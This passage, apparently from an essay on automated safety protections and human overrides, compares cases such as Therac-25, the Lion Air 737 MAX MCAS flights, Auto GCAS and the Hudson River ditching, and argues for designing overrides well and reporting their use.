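| **Therac-25** | Yes, the machine paused | Saw the pause, but not the danger | Yes | Yes, with one key | No |

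The flight before the Lion Air crash is the most useful comparison, because it had the same aircraft and the same faulty sensor but a different crew. After MCAS had activated several times, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. He turned it back on once, but the problem returned, so he left it off and they flew to Jakarta with manual trim. This shows that the override could work for a crew that had never heard of MCAS, if they had time to experiment, but not that Boeing could rely on every crew to do the same.

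The fourth and fifth conditions conflict, since making an override easier to apply also makes it easier to use by habit. One way to meet both is to require physical effort. A 777 pilot has to pull harder to pass a limit, which takes no extra time but is hard to do absent-mindedly. Auto GCAS, whose recovery a fighter pilot can cancel with a firm push of the stick, comes closest to meeting all five conditions. The Therac-25 could have kept its single-key override for minor faults and required a physicist's approval for any fault involving the dose.

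These conditions describe a good override. Whether a machine should have one depends on who is more likely to be right when the user and the machine disagree. During the Hudson landing, the aircraft's sensors were working and the captain was overloaded, so a hard limit was reasonable. On the 737 MAX, the sensor was wrong, and the pilots could see from the horizon or their other instruments that the aircraft was not about to stall. The case for letting a protection overrule the user is particularly weak when it depends on a single sensor.

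### Accidents that did not happen

Accident reports leave out the crashes that protections prevented. If an Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back to avoid a hill and the software prevents a stall, the flight may end without an accident. Investigators will study the stall protection closely only if something else goes wrong, as it did in the Hudson River ditching. Judging protections by how often they appear in accident reports would therefore make them look more dangerous than they are.

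Overrides that work are also missing from accident reports. After the flight before the Lion Air crash, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and another warning light, but the next crew did not learn that the aircraft had been trimming itself nose-down. Investigators studied that flight only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. If every use of a cutout switch had sent an automatic report to the airline and to Boeing, engineers might have found the fault while the aircraft was still on the ground. Such reports would also show how often pilots override a protection safely, which nobody can work out from crashes alone.
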